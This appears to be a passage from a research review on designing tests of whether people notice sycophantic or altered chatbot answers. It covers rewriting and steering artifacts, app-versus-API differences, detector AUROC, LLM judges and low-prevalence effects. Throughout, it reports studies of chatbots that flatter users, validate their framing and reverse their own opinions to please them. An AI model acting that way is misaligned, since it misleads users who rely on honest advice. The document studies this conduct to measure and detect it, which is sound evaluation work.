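
### Clues left by rewriting

Bohacek and colleagues made seven levels of sycophancy by repeatedly rewriting answers, and measured what else changed. Each column below shows averages over 25 answers. An LLM judge scored the last two rows from 0 to 4.

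| Measure | Three rewrites away from sycophancy | Starting answer | One rewrite towards it | Three rewrites towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 351 | 454 | 431 | 370 |
| Hedge rate | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 tokens | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Agreement with the user's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 |

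The starting answers were the longest on average, so a rater who always chose the longest text would often identify them. Hedging was another clue. If the rates are per token, a starting answer had about three hedging words, but fewer than one after a single rewrite towards sycophancy.

The last two rows are more worrying because flattery reached the top of the scale after one rewrite, while agreement with the user barely rose and then fell. A test built from these texts would mostly measure whether people notice flattery, which seems to be easier to spot than sycophantic agreement. The test would also be far too easy, because by the third rewrite some answers addressed the user as "Dearest Supreme Being", and in others the chatbot described itself bowing to the floor.

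Researchers can match the versions for length, layout and number of hedges, but rewriting also introduces differences they didn't think to match. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction, so comparing originals with rewrites also means comparing text with typos to text without them. Their solution is to have a model add the trait being studied to a text that lacks it, then remove it again, and to compare the two rewrites. Both have had their typos corrected, so that difference cancels out.

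Reber and colleagues designed rewriting twice for testing reward models, but the logic also applies to human raters. It works only for changes that rewriting makes in both directions. In the table, rewriting towards sycophancy removes hedges, while rewriting back mostly keeps them, so rewriting twice wouldn't remove that clue.

A detection test needs the model's authentic response, so it can't compare only rewritten texts. It can instead have raters judge the original answer, a sycophantic rewrite and a control rewrite, in which the same model rewords the original with instructions to keep its content, tone and length. In an invented example, raters call 50% of sycophantic rewrites, 20% of control rewrites and 15% of originals altered. Sensitivity (d′) is then 1.04 when sycophantic rewrites are compared with originals, but 0.84 when they are compared with control rewrites. The difference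 of 0.20 comes from traces of rewriting.

Matching answers too closely can also remove cues that users would otherwise notice. If a sycophantic model naturally hedges less, its users may recognise it by that, and a test that restores the hedges would underestimate how well they detect it. Such side effects belong in a test of whether people would notice a particular model, but not in a test of whether they notice sycophancy itself.

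### Clues left by prompts and steering

System prompts meant to change a chatbot's style can also change how competent it seems. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to adopt styles such as concise, friendly and polite, and had an LLM judge compare each reply with one written without a style instruction. Concise replies seemed more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons.

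Asking for both conciseness and expertise didn't remove the trade-off between them. When told only to be concise, Meta's Llama 3 gave the more concise reply in 81% of comparisons and the more expert one in 28%. When told to be both, it gave the more expert reply in 71% but was no longer reliably more concise (48%).

Steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, affects even more traits at once. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had an LLM judge score the output on 67 behaviours. Each change shifted roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which a reader might miss, but the strongest shifts in one model exceeded one point. Length explained at most 19% of the effects, so matching the answers' length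 would leave most of them in place.

Steering Google's Gemma-3-4B to disclose more uncertainty also made it less thorough, so a rater in a test of hedging might pick out the hedged answer because it seemed incomplete. Steering the same model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, so researchers can't infer the side effect of steering one trait from the side effect of steering the other.

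Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, looked for changes in the writing itself. They steered three models on 11 subjects, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and tested each combination of model and subject separately. Ambiguity rose significantly in 94% of the tests, contradiction in 91% and the use of metaphor in 76%. A rater could use any of these changes to spot the steered text, even though they have little to do with preferring immediate rewards.

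In the worst cases, steered answers become incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares steering with prompting, reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered answers and about 88 for prompted ones. People readily take poor quality as a sign of tampering. In a video experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), 126 participants who saw a less clear picture reported a digital alteration, compared with 22 who saw the baseline version.

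Steering is harder to control for than rewriting. Ong and colleagues also steered their models in random directions, but this changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so random steering wouldn't reproduce the side effects that a control needs to share. Adarsh and colleagues tried to cancel side effects by adding a second, correcting direction. This restored the affected quality in 78% of cases and usually kept the intended behaviour. But of the 484 successfully corrected texts they read, only 74% were free of defects, and 16% contained repetition. For a detection test, it would be safer to steer gently, discard defective texts and include answers steered towards an unrelated trait as a comparison.

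### Which answer counts as authentic

A model's "normal settings" depend on how people reach it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four chatbots' consumer apps with their programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. They submitted 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum that had judged their writers to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o scored the replies using the definitions from the ELEPHANT benchmark. They also presented 1,000 other conflicts from both sides.

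| Model | Behaviour | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Validating the user | 74.4% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Indirectness | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | Accepting the user's framing | 62.8% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Clearing both parties to a conflict | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The apps were more sycophantic in most comparisons, but DeepSeek was an exception. Companies may give their apps extra instructions or features, though Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these caused the differences.

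Most sycophancy research uses APIs rather than the apps most people use. If researchers test daily users of the Gemini app with authentic answers from the API, those users may find the authentic answer unusually cold and choose a mildly sycophantic rewrite that resembles what they normally see. The researchers would count that as an error, although the users had correctly recognised the app's usual manner.

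Even a single app can give different authentic answers to the same post. Klem and Peters submitted each post to the apps three times, in separate conversations. All three replies received the same label in 75.8% of cases overall, but in only 66.5% for indirectness. Two authentic answers can therefore differ in the trait that researchers want to alter. The model behind the app can also change without warning. On May 5, 2026, during the data collection, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a newer one, and the researchers had to select the old one explicitly from then on.

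A study should therefore report the model version, the app or API, the settings and the dates, and collect several authentic answers to each question. The "neutral" starting answers used by Bohacek and colleagues don't count as authentic, because a system prompt specified how sycophantic the model should be.

### What a single answer can reveal

Some alterations may leave few traces in the text. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied reversals, in which a model abandons its opinion to please the user. The researchers asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. Each model answered each question 30 times, and the researchers kept only topics on which it gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation, with the user expressing the opposite preference.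 If the model switched sides, they labelled the new answer sycophantic.

The detectors saw only the final answer, without the user's message or the model's usual opinion. The models also had instructions not to mention the user's preference. An answer that called something bad and gave reasons could have been the model's sincere opinion or a reversal of it, and the detectors had no second answer to compare it with.

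Jiang and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how hits and false alarms rise together as a detector lowers its threshold for calling an answer sycophantic. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = P(a random sycophantic answer scores higher than a random non-sycophantic one),

with ties counting as half. Say a detector gives two sycophantic answers scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two others 0.6 and 0.3. The sycophantic answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is equivalent to the percentage correct in a two-option test, and it doesn't depend on where the detector sets its threshold.

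The best type of detector, a small language model trained on labelled answers from one family of models at a time, averaged 70.1%, or a d′ of about 0.75. Its results ranged from 88.1% for Mistral's models to 59.7% for Google's Gemini. Two LLM judges without this training averaged 59.0% and 53.6%, close to chance, but both were small models from 2024.

The text contained more clues than the 70.1% result reflected. A detector trained on several model families together reached 87.3% on an open family it hadn't seen and 79.5% on OpenAI's models. It may have learned how models argue for a position they don't usually take. It may also have learned that an answer against a widely shared norm, such as cleaning up after pets, is probably a reversal. People could use common sense to make the same inference.

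A test of whether users can recognise a reversal should show raters the user's message as well as the answer. Raters would find the task even easier if they also saw the model's answer to a neutral version of the question, but few users see such an answer.

### Machine scores as a yardstick

LLM judges also struggle to tell one kind of sycophancy from another. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) had a Gemma model respond to 948 socially awkward situations while playing five characters: three that were sycophantic in different ways, one that was balanced and one that was strictly honest. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified which character had produced a response 57.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

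| Sycophantic character | Correctly identified by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| A charmer who flatters to win approval | 72.0% |
| A warm person who wants harmony | 48.6% |
| An anxious person who fears conflict | 18.7% |

If the five characters were equally common, GPT-4o-mini must have been right about 75% of the time for the two non-sycophantic ones. It mainly had difficulty identifying the motives for agreeing. In one situation, a doctor praised a patient who had private doubts about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor and kept quiet about the doubts, so the text gave little indication of their motives.

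A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could identify the character perfectly. The activity was recorded just after the model had read its instructions and before it wrote anything, so the classifier may have been detecting the instructions, and its accuracy doesn't show that the responses contained hidden clues.

Judges can also score low because they set the threshold between labels in the wrong place. Bohacek and colleagues asked two Gemini models to label only the starting answers and the two extremes as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting. On the main dataset, the judges were right 54% to 64% of the time, which seems poor for such exaggerated texts. They probably labelled many starting answers sycophantic, since those answers already leaned that way and a Gemini judge had ranked the seven levels well. A judge that got every extreme answer right and every starting answer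 wrong would score 67%.

A classifier's score is useful because it sets a minimum for how much can be detected from a text. People may score higher if they know the subject, the chatbot's usual manner or the user's circumstances. A better classifier may also find clues that the old one missed, as the detectors trained on several families did.

An LLM judge is a risky answer key because it may find sycophancy where people don't. Klem and Peters had two people label 100 of the answers that GPT-4o had scored. On the answers where the two people agreed, they judged that the chatbot had accepted a doubtful framing in 30.1% of cases, while GPT-4o judged that it had in 51.8%. A study that used GPT-4o's labels as the answer key could therefore mark people wrong for noticing that an answer was fine. Researchers can avoid this by altering the answers themselves and having people check that the alterations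 worked as intended.

### When altered answers are rare

In many detection tests, half the texts are altered. The share may be far lower in everyday use, and research on airport security and medical scans suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% simply because targets became rarer. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most a tenth of images contain one.

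When targets are rare, people miss more of them mostly because they become less willing to report one, not because they become worse at seeing it. This change in response bias can work in either direction. In an experiment on fake identity cards described in *You shall not pass*, participants made more mistakes on whichever type of face pair was rarer, matching or mismatching.

The next table applies this to an invented rater with a d′ of 1.

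| Share of answers altered | Rater's threshold | Altered answers flagged | Authentic answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unbiased | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 2% | Unbiased | 69% | 31% | 4% |
| 2% | Stricter (*c* = 0.8) | 38% | 10% | 7% |

With the stricter threshold, the rater labels 89% of all answers correctly, but a rater who called every answer authentic would get 98% right. Studies of rare alterations should therefore report hits and false alarms separately.

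Chatbot users may not respond to rarity as baggage screeners do, because the effect depends on feedback. People who find out after every image whether they were right soon learn that "nothing there" is nearly always correct. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which the effect disappeared without feedback. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and people counted more borderline cases as part of the rare category. Chatbot users rarely find out whether an answer was altered, so rarity alone may not make them more trusting. They might even start to mistake ordinary politeness for flattery. No one seems to have tested this with chatbot answers, and reading advice is very different from scanning an image.

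Adding targets to a test can lead people to find more of them without making people more perceptive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment that inserted fake tumours into a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to 20%, and they got no better at telling targets from non-targets. Altering half the answers in a detection test could similarly raise the hit rate by making people more willing to say "altered".

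### Warned, tired and uninvolved raters

A warning, like a high share of altered items, can make raters more suspicious, but suspicion doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the news-judging experiment in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious (a correlation of 0.20) but barely more accurate (a correlation below 0.12).

Long sessions can lower scores. In the same experiment, participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% to 60.9% as they judged more items, while their accuracy at spotting AI text stayed at about 56%. If the hardest alteration always comes last, researchers could mistake the effects of tiredness for difficulty. They should keep sessions short and vary the order.

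Most raters are paid to read someone else's conversation. They may notice flattery more easily than the user it is aimed at, but they don't know the facts behind the user's question and have less reason to read closely. Their scores could therefore be higher or lower than those of real users.

### A test that avoids these faults

A better study could begin with 1,600 regular users of one chatbot app. Over four weeks, each would ask it 20 questions about real decisions they were facing and say which way they were leaning. They would use a research page that passed their questions to the app, with the model version fixed and memory switched off. The first 19 answers would be authentic, giving everyone recent examples of how the app normally answers.

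The researchers would randomly divide participants into ten groups of 160, and only the twentieth answer would differ:

- One group would get another authentic answer.
- One would get a control rewrite.
- The other eight would get an answer that was more sycophantic, more hedged, different in its values or different in style, in a mild or a strong version.

The same model would produce all the rewrites, matched for length and layout except where the alteration required a difference. Before the study, a separate panel would read sample rewrites to check the strength of each alteration. For sycophancy, the strong version could score about 1.4 points above the authentic answer on the eight-statement scale from the Toronto study, similar to the gap between that study's sycophantic and challenging bots, and the mild version could score about 0.4 points above the authentic answer. A simple classifier,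 given only the features that were supposed to match, could show whether leftover clues distinguish control rewrites from altered ones.

Right after the last answer, participants would say whether it seemed different from the chatbot's usual answers, how sure they were and what had changed. Nobody would have been warned, and only one answer in 20 would have been altered. The control group would provide the false-alarm rate. With 160 people per group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 20% of people noticed an alteration and 10% raised a false alarm.

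The researchers would then explain the study's purpose and test prompted detection. Each participant would submit six new questions. They would see two answers to each of these, and to each of six questions from another participant, and choose the authentic answer in each pair. Comparing the two sets would show whether people are worse at judging answers to their own questions. Some pairs would contain an authentic answer and its control rewrite. If participants chose correctly in more than 50% of those pairs, they would be detecting traces of rewriting.

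To measure how the rarity of altered answers affects the scores, the researchers would have two further groups of app users each label 40 answers, one at a time over several days and without feedback. One group would see 20 altered answers and the other would see two. The researchers would report d′ and response bias separately for each group.

Because participants would be asking about real decisions, the researchers should exclude urgent medical, legal and financial questions. They should also show everyone the authentic twentieth answer right after the questionnaire, before anyone can act on the altered one.
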